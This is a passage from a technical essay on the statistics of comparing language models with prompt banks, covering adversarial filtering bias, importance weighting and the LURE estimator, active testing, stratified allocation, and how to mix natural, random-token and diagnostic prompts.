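A perfect search would find the ten prompts and report an average of 0.50, which is 34 times the mean. Fresh responses to those prompts would average 0.50 again, because the differences are real. The figure is correct for those ten prompts but a very poor estimate for the other 990.

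Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. A third model, derived from A, is also 90% accurate and shares half of A's errors.

| Questions in the bank | Model A | A's relative | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The 100 that A gets wrong | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| The 190 that A or B gets wrong | 47% | 71% | 47% |

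The three models are equally accurate, but testing them on a bank of A's errors makes B look far better than A and A's relative. Adding B's errors to the bank makes the comparison between A and B fair, but it also gives A's relative an advantage over both, because nobody searched for the relative's errors.

### Banks filtered with one model's errors

Researchers have often made benchmarks harder through adversarial filtering, which removes the questions that one model, the adversary, can easily answer. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the choice of adversary matters, using 18 models, all now obsolete, and four sets of questions on language understanding.

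Their filtering program, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of random subsets of the questions. It removes the questions that most of these classifiers answer correctly, then repeats the process. The researchers used each of the 18 models in turn as the adversary to filter each set, then ranked all 18 on the questions that remained.

Filtering made the questions harder. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score 33%. But the rankings changed from one adversary to another. Phang and colleagues point out that when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few answers can move a model several places, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise.

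Models fine-tuned from the same base as the adversary usually fell several places in the ranking, and none rose, which is harder to attribute to chance. ANLI, a benchmark of questions that people wrote to fool a particular model, showed signs of the same effect. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-large, that model scored well below what guessing would give, while most others scored about the same as guessing.

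Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, filtered questions with a much newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. He started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and wanted to remove those that a model could answer from the four options alone. He showed the model only the options, in eight random orders, and rejected a question if it chose correctly at least five times, which left 8,128 questions. The table shows how often three models then chose the right option with the question hidden. Guessing would give 25%.

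| Model | Questions kept | Questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, used for filtering | 20.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.6 leads Haiku by 31 points on the kept questions but trails it by one point on the rejected ones. Combining the two groups in their original proportions gives a lead of about 21 points, so filtering with Haiku exaggerated the gap by about half. The combined lead is approximate because the figures for rejected questions come from a sample of 200.

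Filtering removed questions that were easy for other models too. Eleven of the twelve other models scored 52% to 79% on the rejected questions. However, models that tended to choose the same options as Haiku also tended to have larger drops in score after filtering. The correlation was 0.89 across the twelve models, but it fell to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, which chose option A on 92% of the questions regardless of the options' content. Ovcharov drew his conclusions only from models that had not been used to select the questions, which is a suitable precaution for any filtered question bank.

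The effect of adversarial filtering on models from the adversary's own family is hard to measure when the families also differ in ability. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety test, used models from five families to filter its questions. It reports a large difference in safety scores between models from those families and other models, and attributes this to the strength of the Claude and GPT models in the first group rather than to filtering. That explanation is plausible, but comparing the two groups can't establish it. Filtering with each model in turn, as Phang and colleagues did, is a better test because each model serves as its own comparison.

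Family effects may also be smaller when nobody chooses prompts based on a model's errors. *BenchBench* (2026), which had language models write test suites, found that belonging to the same family as the model that wrote the suite had a measurable but usually modest effect on a model's scores.

### Faulty questions among the errors

A search for a model's errors also collects questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong key, and a model answers 95% of the other 980 correctly. If it also answers the 20 faulty questions correctly, all 20 will be scored as errors. Together with the 49 real errors, that makes 69 apparent errors, 29% of which come from faulty questions. For a model that is 99% accurate, the faulty share rises to 67%, so the problem grows as models improve.

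*SABRE* (2026) keeps only the questions about images that a filtering model gets wrong, and therefore requires a person to check every one. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger adversaries left questions on which the original annotators had agreed less. They could not tell how many of these were mislabelled and how many were ambiguous or hard.

An ambiguous question can still be useful for comparing two models, since their answers may show that they interpret it differently. But those answers are poor evidence that one model is less accurate.

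### What each remedy repairs

Investigators have several remedies, and most studies that select prompts need more than one.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples for selection and measurement | Discrepancies inflated by noise | The prompts are still unrepresentative |
| Equal search effort against every model | An unfair disadvantage for the model searched hardest | Scores still describe only the selected prompts |
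| The full search repeated on identical models | Ignorance of how large a difference the search reports when there is none | The prompts are still unrepresentative |
| Separate reporting | An overall mean that depends on how many selected prompts the bank contains | The selected prompts contribute nothing to the estimated average |
| Random selection with recorded probabilities | The changed population | The estimate applies only to the pool of candidates |

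The investigator discards the responses used in the search and measures the discrepancy on new ones. The border-input method, for example, finds each prompt with three requests and then samples it again. New responses show only that the discrepancy persists on the prompts already found, so a claim about a kind of prompt, such as questions with irregular verbs, also requires testing new prompts of that kind.

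The search should use the same source of candidate prompts, number of attempts and stopping rule for every model. If two models each fail on one prompt in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts would find about ten failures in one model, while 1,000 attempts would find about one in the other. Using the same number of attempts may not be enough if the investigator has the weights of only one model, since a search that uses the weights can find more failures in the same number of attempts than one that uses only text.

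The investigator can extend the null comparison to the search itself by running the search on identical models, as Google DeepMind's team did with its difference-finding agent. This is especially useful when an agent reads responses, revises its hypothesis and writes a conclusion, because choosing prompts is then hard to separate from measuring the results.

Investigators should report the average discrepancies for random and adversarially selected prompts separately, and say how many candidates the search examined. A combined average depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the models. Suppose a bank contains 900 random prompts with an average discrepancy of 0.0149 and 100 selected prompts with an average of 0.50. The overall mean is 0.063, more than four times the average for the random prompts. With 800 random prompts and 200 selected ones, it would be 0.112, although the models are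 the same.

### Random selection with recorded probabilities

Selected prompts can contribute to an estimate of the overall average if the investigator draws them at random and records the probability of each draw. In the example of 1,000 prompts, suppose each draw has a 50% chance of coming from the ten prompts with large discrepancies and a 50% chance of coming from the other 990. The investigator puts each prompt back after drawing it. The raw average is then expected to be

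$$0.5\times 0.50+0.5\times 0.01=0.255.$$

To correct this, the investigator divides the probability that a uniform draw would give a prompt by the probability it actually had. Each of the ten had a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.001, so its weight is 0.02. Each of the others had a probability of 0.5/990, so its weight is 1.98. The weighted average is expected to be

$$0.5\times 0.02\times 0.50+0.5\times 1.98\times 0.01=0.0149,$$

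which is the true mean. Statisticians call this importance weighting. It works because the selection probabilities cancel. If $d_i$ is the discrepancy on prompt $i$ and $q_i$ is its probability of selection, the expected value of one weighted draw from a pool of $N$ prompts is

$$\sum_i q_i\,\frac{d_i}{Nq_i}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i.$$

The weighted estimate is also much more precise than one from a uniform sample. A uniform sample of 100 prompts, drawn with replacement, has a 37% chance of missing all ten large discrepancies. The table compares several ways of drawing prompts.

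| Where the draws come from | Expected raw average | Expected weighted average | Standard deviation of one weighted draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts equally | 0.0149 | 0.0149 | 0.049 |
| Half from the ten, half from the other 990 | 0.255 | 0.0149 | 0.0049 |
| 90% from the ten, 10% from the whole pool | 0.451 | 0.0149 | 0.028 |
| Half from ten prompts wrongly expected to differ, half from the rest | 0.012 | 0.0149 | 0.070 |
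| Only from the ten | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0 |

When half the draws come from the ten prompts that matter, the standard deviation is a tenth of what it is under uniform sampling, so the investigator needs about a hundredth as many draws for the same precision. If the investigator picks the wrong ten, the estimate is still unbiased but needs about twice as many draws as uniform sampling. The ten that matter then turn up rarely, and each has a large effect on the result when it does.

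The weights recover the average over the pool, which matches the average over users' requests only if the pool is a random sample of those requests. If a language model wrote the prompts in the pool, the weighted average applies to prompts written by that model.

### The LURE estimator

Investigators usually prefer not to draw the same prompt twice, and the simple weights are then no longer correct. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, solved this problem with the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. They designed it for choosing training examples, but their proof that it is unbiased does not depend on what the investigator averages. Applied to discrepancies, it is

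$$\hat D_{\text{LURE}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,d_{i_m},\qquad v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{r_m-1}\left(\frac{1}{r_m q_m}-1\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts in the pool, $M$ is the number of draws and $i_m$ is the prompt chosen on draw $m$. Just before that draw, $r_m=N-m+1$ prompts are left in the pool, and $q_m$ is the probability of picking $i_m$ from them. If the remaining prompts are all equally likely, the term in brackets is zero and the weight is 1. A prompt with probability above $1/r_m$ gets a weight below 1, and one with a lower probability gets a weight above 1. The fraction $(N-M)/(r_m-1)$ balances early and late draws so that the expected weight is 1 for each.

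Suppose a pool has four prompts, three with a discrepancy of 0.1 and one with 0.5, so the mean is 0.2. The investigator draws two. On each draw, the 0.5 prompt has a 50% chance of selection if it is still in the pool, and the others split the remaining 50% equally.

| Discrepancies drawn, in order | Probability | Raw average | LURE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.1 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.217 |
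| 0.1, then 0.5 | 25% | 0.30 | 0.233 |
| 0.1, then 0.1 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.133 |
| Average over all outcomes | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Each LURE estimate has some error, but the errors average out to zero over repeated runs. The raw average would still be 0.05 too high however many times the investigator repeated the procedure.

### Why weighting cannot rescue a list of top scorers

Most searches keep the highest-scoring prompts and discard the rest, so every discarded prompt has a selection probability of zero. No weight can make up for a prompt that could never appear. Farquhar and colleagues show that LURE then underestimates the average by exactly the excluded prompts' contribution,

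$$\mathbb{E}[\hat D_{\text{LURE}}]=D-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in I}d_i,$$

where $I$ is the set of excluded prompts and $D$ is here the average over the pool. In the example of 1,000 prompts, the 990 excluded ones contribute 0.0099, so the weighted average falls to 0.005 from a true value of 0.0149. The raw average is far too high, at 0.50. Every weighted draw gives the same answer, which makes the result look precise, but the investigator can't calculate the missing 0.0099 without measuring some of the excluded prompts.

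The remedy is to give every prompt some chance of selection from the start. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either turning the search's scores into probabilities with softmax, or usually choosing the top-scoring prompt and otherwise choosing one uniformly at random. The chance should not be too small. If only 10% of draws come from the whole pool, each of the 990 ordinary prompts has a weight of 10, so a few of them can dominate the estimate.

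Even this is impossible for prompts that a search builds word by word, such as Golan and colleagues' synthetic sentences, because there is no fixed pool and nobody can say how likely the search was to produce each sentence. Investigators can report discrepancies on such prompts, but they can't weight the results to represent other prompts.

### Active testing

Drawing test items with recorded probabilities is called active testing. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) used LURE to estimate a model's average error when correct answers are expensive to obtain. The ideal is to draw each item with a probability proportional to the model's error on it, because every weighted draw would then equal the true average. In the example of 1,000 prompts, about 34% of the draws would come from the ten with large discrepancies.

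Nobody knows the errors in advance, so Kossen and colleagues predicted them with another model, called a surrogate. They also gave every item a minimum probability of being selected, in case the surrogate was badly wrong. For the same precision, active testing needed about a quarter as many labelled images as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100. Without the weights, the error estimated from the selected images was clearly too high.

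The results depended on the surrogate. When Kossen and colleagues had only 250 training images from Fashion-MNIST and used the tested model as its own surrogate, active testing did worse than random sampling. A random forest, a much simpler model, was the best surrogate in that experiment, apparently because its mistakes differed from the tested model's.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, applied the method to text classification with Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models. To save compute, they made the surrogate by putting a few labelled examples in a model's prompt, and did not update it afterwards. Llama 2 surrogates reduced estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for testing a 70-billion-parameter model.

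The larger surrogate failed on one dataset, a set of film reviews. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 reviews on which the tested model did worst and found that 75% had the wrong label. After they removed reviews with very large errors, the problem disappeared. A good surrogate presumably predicts a small error on a mislabelled review, so the review is unlikely to be selected but gets a large weight if it is.

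Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine LURE with cheap predictions for the whole pool. Applied to discrepancies, the method could use people's judgments as the true values $d_i$ and an automatic measure as the prediction $\tilde d_i$. It replaces each $d_i$ in the LURE formula with

$$d_i-\lambda(\tilde d_i-\tilde D),$$

where $\tilde D$ is the average prediction over the pool and $\lambda$ controls the size of the correction. Suppose people score a prompt at 0.50, the automatic measure scores it at 0.45 and the automatic average is 0.02. With $\lambda=1$, the adjusted value is 0.50 − 0.43 = 0.07. The corrections add up to zero over the pool, so they don't bias the estimate if the investigator fixes $\lambda$ in advance. If the predictions are good, the adjusted values vary less than the original ones, and the estimate becomes more precise.

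Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on four tabular datasets and two image datasets, with up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. It usually had a lower median squared error than both random sampling and LURE. Its 90% confidence intervals were narrower than those of the alternatives and needed no more labels to reach the intended coverage.

However, random sampling beat LURE on both image sets, including CIFAR-100, where Kossen and colleagues had found that LURE halved the number of labels needed. The two studies used different models and surrogates, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suspect that their surrogate predicted the errors poorly. An investigator who can't check the surrogate should therefore not assume that LURE will save effort.

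They did not test language models, and Berrada and colleagues did so only on questions with a fixed list of answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to generated text. Neyman allocation divides a pool into groups and samples more from groups that are large or have widely varying results. The method came close to the ideal allocation on several benchmarks.

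All these studies estimated one model's error against correct answers, so there is little direct evidence about how much effort active testing saves when estimating the discrepancy between two models. It may save none if software can easily compute the discrepancy, because an investigator who has already run both models on every candidate prompt can average the discrepancy over the whole pool without weights.

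## How to combine the kinds in one bank

An investigator can put several kinds of prompt in one bank, but should not average results over all of them, because the average depends on how many prompts of each kind the bank contains. This example of one pair of models shows the problem.

| Kind of prompt | Average discrepancy | Prompts in bank A | Prompts in bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.02 | 500 | 100 |
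| Random-token | 0.08 | 150 | 150 |
| Rare-token | 0.20 | 100 | 500 |
| Diagnostic | 0.03 | 150 | 150 |
| Mean over all 900 prompts | | 0.052 | 0.132 |

The same two models appear two and a half times as far apart on bank B. The mix can also reverse a ranking. Suppose another pair of models has discrepancies of 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.03 on the same four kinds. Its mean is 0.063 on bank A and 0.081 on bank B, so it looks further apart than the original pair on A and closer together on B. This pair differs three times as much as the original pair on natural prompts, which users would probably care about most.

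It is better to report each kind separately, with its own number of prompts, confidence interval and null comparison. Most of the 0.20 on rare tokens may be run-to-run noise.

Separate figures can also help explain a result by showing differences that an overall average would hide. In *TokenPrint*, Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen and Llama families differed most on Chinese-language prompts, where the Qwen models were 6.2 times as similar to one another as to the Llama models. The ratio was much smaller on computer code, where the similarity was 0.14 among the Qwen models and 0.08 between the two families.

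### Averages with stated weights

If a single figure is necessary, its weights should come from a stated target distribution, not from the number of prompts of each kind in the bank. If the target is ordinary users' requests, random-token prompts have a weight of practically zero, so they don't belong in the average, though they can stay in the bank for another purpose.

The method is most useful for groups that do occur in the target distribution. If group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of it, and a random sample of $n_k$ prompts from the group has an average discrepancy $\bar d_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$, then the stratified mean and its variance are

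$$\hat D_{\text{st}}=\sum_k w_k\,\bar d_k,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat D_{\text{st}})=\sum_k\frac{w_k^2 s_k^2}{n_k}.$$

This corrects for a bank whose mix of prompts differs from the target's, as importance weighting does. The variance formula assumes that each group is much larger than the sample drawn from it.

Suppose 80% of a company's requests are ordinary questions, 15% are about code, and 5% contain pasted web text with rare tokens. If the average discrepancies for these groups are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, weighting each by its share of requests gives a stratified mean of 0.016 + 0.0075 + 0.01 = 0.0335, however many prompts the bank has in each group.

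The number of prompts does affect the precision. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when

$$n_k\propto w_k s_k,$$

so prompts should go where weight times standard deviation is largest. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the rule by minimizing a sum of terms $a_k/n_k$. At the minimum, moving a prompt from one group to another no longer helps, which requires $a_k/n_k^2$ to be the same for every group. Setting $a_k=w_k^2s_k^2$ gives the rule. It is called Neyman allocation, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces it to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

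If the standard deviations in the company's three groups are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, 900 prompts give the following results.

| Allocation | Ordinary | Code | Pasted text | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to each group's share | 720 | 135 | 45 | 0.0036 |
| Equal | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0.0027 |
| Neyman | 480 | 180 | 240 | 0.0025 |

Proportional allocation would need about twice as many prompts to match the precision of Neyman allocation. It would also give only a rough estimate for pasted text alone, since 45 prompts give a standard error of 0.06 on a discrepancy of 0.20.

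Nobody knows the standard deviations in advance. *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, describes the usual solution, which is to estimate them from a pilot that uses a small part of the budget, then allocate the rest accordingly. But a small pilot can miss rare differences. If 20 ordinary questions all show zero discrepancy, their estimated standard deviation is zero, and the rule would allocate no more prompts to ordinary questions, which make up 80% of the target distribution. Every group therefore needs a minimum number of prompts.

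*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* avoids a pilot by asking a smaller model each question ten times. It groups the questions by how much those answers vary in meaning and uses the smaller model's consistency to estimate each group's standard deviation. To guard against bad predictions, it adds a constant to every estimate, large enough that no group can receive more than about 1.7 times as many prompts, relative to its size, as any other. Even with this limit, the method needed on average 22.9% fewer labels than uniform sampling to estimate one model's errors with the same precision.

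Proportional allocation is safer when the investigator has no good estimate of the standard deviations. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) cites the standard result that proportional allocation gives a lower variance than simple random sampling if the groups are large. In the company's case the gain is small, because a simple random sample of 900 requests would have a standard error of 0.0038.

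### More prompts or more responses

The investigator also has to choose between sending more prompts and sending the same prompts more often. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance of an average score into two parts. With $n$ independent questions and $K$ responses to each, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{questions}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2}{K}\right),$$

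where $\sigma_{\text{questions}}^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2$ is the average variance between responses to the same question. Repeating requests reduces only the second part.

In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between responses to the same question is 1/6. Two responses per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. With 1,000 requests, asking 1,000 questions once each gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while asking 100 questions ten times each gives 3.2.

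The same reasoning applies to comparing two models. Suppose their chances of a right answer have a correlation of 0.5 across questions. By Miller's formula, with 198 questions and one response to each, the models must differ by 12.9 points for a test to have 80% power. Ten responses per question lower that to 6.8 points, and using the same number of requests to ask 1,980 different questions once each would lower it to 4.1. Miller's printed figures for the first two cases, 13.2 and 7.5, are slightly too high because he takes one variance as 1/9 instead of 1/12.

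It is therefore better to spend money on new prompts than on repeating old ones, unless good prompts are scarce, as with diagnostic tasks that experts have to write and check. Some repetition is still necessary for discrepancies such as the MMD, which need at least two responses from each model to measure run-to-run variation. Using several prompts also helps to detect changes. In a test of border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues found that sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

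Similar prompts add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this with clustered standard errors, which treat questions about the same passage as related, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34. An investigator who fills a bank from templates should likewise treat each template as a cluster.

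Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In his example of true-or-false questions, moving from temperature 1 to 0 removes the run-to-run variation but triples the variance between questions, because every probability becomes 0 or 1. Border inputs do rely on low temperatures, but they are used to detect a change, not to estimate an average.

### Testing several kinds for any change

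To find out whether a model has changed at all, the investigator can test each kind of prompt separately. A change that appears only on rare tokens might disappear in a pooled test dominated by natural prompts. However, every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Four independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have an 18.5% chance of raising at least one:

$$1-0.95^4\approx 0.185.$$

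The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with four tests a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0125. Holm's method gives the same protection and is slightly more sensitive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.010 for rare tokens, 0.015 for random tokens, 0.030 for natural prompts and 0.20 for diagnostic tasks, Bonferroni flags only the rare tokens. Holm's method also flags the random tokens, because 0.015 is below 0.0167, but stops at the natural prompts, because 0.030 is above 0.025.

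The correction reduces statistical power. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold has only about 62% at 0.0125, and would need roughly 42% more prompts to get back to 80%. Permutation tests also need enough responses to make p-values below 0.0125 possible. With one prompt of each kind, that means at least five responses per model.

If a change usually affects all four kinds together, Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary. The investigator can instead shuffle the model labels within every prompt in the bank, record the largest of the four standardized differences after each shuffle, and count how often it matches or exceeds the largest observed difference. This accounts for any dependence between the tests.

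### A design for each purpose

The proportions below are examples based on the evidence for each kind, and no experiment has compared them with alternatives.

| Purpose | Example of a bank | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate what users will notice | 90% natural, 10% adversarially selected for severe failures | Average discrepancy on the natural prompts |
| Detect any change | 50% border inputs, 30% natural, 20% diagnostic | Corrected p-value for each kind |
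| Explain a difference | 50% diagnostic, 30% matched controls, 20% natural | Adjusted effect for each suspected ability |
| Identify a model's origin | 50% obscure facts and code, 35% random words, 15% rare-token | Similarity compared with that of unrelated models |

A bank meant to estimate what users will notice should consist almost entirely of prompts sampled at random from the target distribution. The adversarially selected prompts cover severe failures that a sample of this size would probably miss, and their results should not count toward the average.

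In a bank for detecting changes, border inputs give the most sensitivity per dollar when a service returns only text, though each endpoint needs its own set. If the service returns log probabilities, one-letter prompts can replace border inputs. Natural prompts guard against a provider that routes very short requests to a different version, and longer diagnostic tasks can catch changes that don't affect the first token.

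To explain a difference, the investigator runs the natural prompts first, because the responses can suggest which abilities to test. Diagnostic tasks then show whether the suggestion was right. These tasks need enough items to test several abilities separately, and controls that match the items in form.

For identifying a model's origin, the evidence favours prompts on which unrelated models disagree. *TokenPrint* found that questions any competent model can answer contributed little, while questions about obscure facts helped to separate model families. Random words also work well. When *LLM DNA* replaced its whole bank with 600 prompts of 100 random words each, its predictions of which models were related improved slightly. Rare tokens have the smallest share of the bank because they may reveal only that two models share a tokenizer.

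### Fixing and maintaining the bank

The investigator should fix the bank, the measure of discrepancy, the weights, the number of responses and the planned tests before comparing any models. Otherwise it is easy to drop prompts that give inconvenient results or to choose the mix that gives 0.132 instead of 0.052. *TokenPrint* chose its 250 prompts and 13 subject areas before calculating any similarities and did not change them afterwards.

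Sending the same prompts to both models also improves precision. In Miller's example, the two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. Comparing the models question by question then halves the variance of their average difference, relative to treating the two sets of scores as unrelated. This requires keeping the result for every prompt, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, works from a table of individual items rather than two averages.

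The investigator should hold out part of the bank while exploring the results. If the responses to 800 prompts suggest that an update made a model worse at negation, the investigator can test this on the 200 held-out prompts. The split has to be random within each kind of prompt, so the two parts differ only by chance.

A held-out part can also help detect leaked items, which are prompts that have entered a model's training data. Suppose a model answers 90% of 800 published questions correctly and 80% of 200 held-out ones. The standard error of the gap is about 3 points, so a 10-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, sending held-out prompts to a commercial service discloses them to the provider, so the investigator should use them sparingly and treat them as published once they have been sent many times.

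Some prompts can go out of date even if they never leak. Fifteen of the *TokenPrint* prompts are about current facts, such as who runs OpenAI or which version of Python is the latest. Two models may answer these differently only because one has more recent training data.

Replacing prompts can shift the results in a way that looks like a change in the models. If an investigator replaces a fifth of a bank, and the average discrepancy is 0.07 on the new prompts but was 0.02 on the ones they replaced, the overall mean rises by 0.01. Each edition of the bank therefore needs a version number and a list of changes, and replacements should come from the same source or template as the prompts they replace. The investigator can run the old and new editions on the same models to measure how much the replacement changed the result.

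Once a provider withdraws a model, the investigator can no longer collect its responses to new prompts. To prepare for this, the investigator can collect every model's responses to some spare prompts while the models are still available. When a prompt leaks, a spare can then replace it without leaving a gap in the older results.

### A study that mixed natural and unnatural text

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) used four kinds of text to find out whether a model can report its own linguistic knowledge, as a person can say which of two sentences sounds better. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

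Each item in the word-prediction experiment was an unfinished text with two possible last words. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave the two words, then asked the model which word was the better continuation. If a model can report its own knowledge, its answers should match its probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

Natural text makes this hard to test. After "declaring his love to her and proposing", every competent model prefers "marriage" to "fielder", so one model's answers will match any other model's probabilities. Song and colleagues therefore added two sets of unnatural text with no correct answer, on which models had more room to differ. Each of the four sets contained 1,000 items:

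- sentences from important Wikipedia articles, which were probably in the models' training data
- sentences from news published in late October 2024, after most of the models' training data ended
- nonsense made by replacing the words of the news sentences with others of the same part of speech
- sequences of randomly chosen words.

The clearest comparison is among versions of OLMo, because some differ only in the random seed used for training. The table shows how strongly one OLMo model's answers correlated with another's probabilities, and how much more strongly they correlated with its own probabilities.

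| Text | Correlation with other OLMo models | Increase for the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.003 |
| Nonsense | 0.155 | 0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.008 |

None of the increases was statistically significant. Across all 21 models, Song and colleagues again found no advantage for a model's own probabilities once they accounted for how similar the models were.

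The unnatural sets made the negative result more convincing. With Wikipedia and news alone, a critic could have argued that the models had access to their own knowledge, but that this was hidden because they agreed on the right answers. Correlations were much lower on unnatural text, so a small effect would have been harder to detect there. But the answers still carried some information, because they matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones.

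The random set had a flaw. The researchers chose pairs of last words that were equally common when all forms of a word were counted together, but the exact forms differed in frequency, and the models gave slightly higher probabilities to the more common form. The unnatural sets were meant to avoid preferences that all models share, so random text needs checking as carefully as natural text.

Song and colleagues analysed each of the four sets separately, so readers can see that the conclusion held on all of them and did not depend on the number of items of each kind.

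### The missing test of a full mixture

No published study appears to start with a bank of all six kinds and remove one at a time. Such a study would show whether each kind adds anything that the others don't. It would have to reassign the removed kind's requests to the remaining kinds, because otherwise the bank might do worse just because it was smaller.

*TokenPrint* comes closest, since it removed one subject area at a time. With all 13 areas, it separated related from unrelated models with a ROC AUC of 0.859. Without any one of them, the AUC was between 0.858 and 0.870, so no single area was essential. However, removing all the areas of obscure knowledge together weakened the results. When several parts of a bank do the same job, removing only one at a time can therefore make each look dispensable. All the *TokenPrint* prompts were meaningful text, so the study did not test the removal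 of random or rare tokens. The random-word experiment for *LLM DNA* replaced the whole bank and did not test a mixture.

The case for combining all the kinds therefore rests on what each kind does separately. Natural prompts can represent users, border inputs can reveal very small changes, and diagnostic tasks can isolate an ability, so a bank with all three should support more conclusions than a bank with one. This argument is plausible for an investigator with several questions, but weaker for one with a single question, because each added kind takes requests away from the most useful one and may require a stricter threshold. Someone who only wants to know what users will notice could reasonably use only natural prompts.
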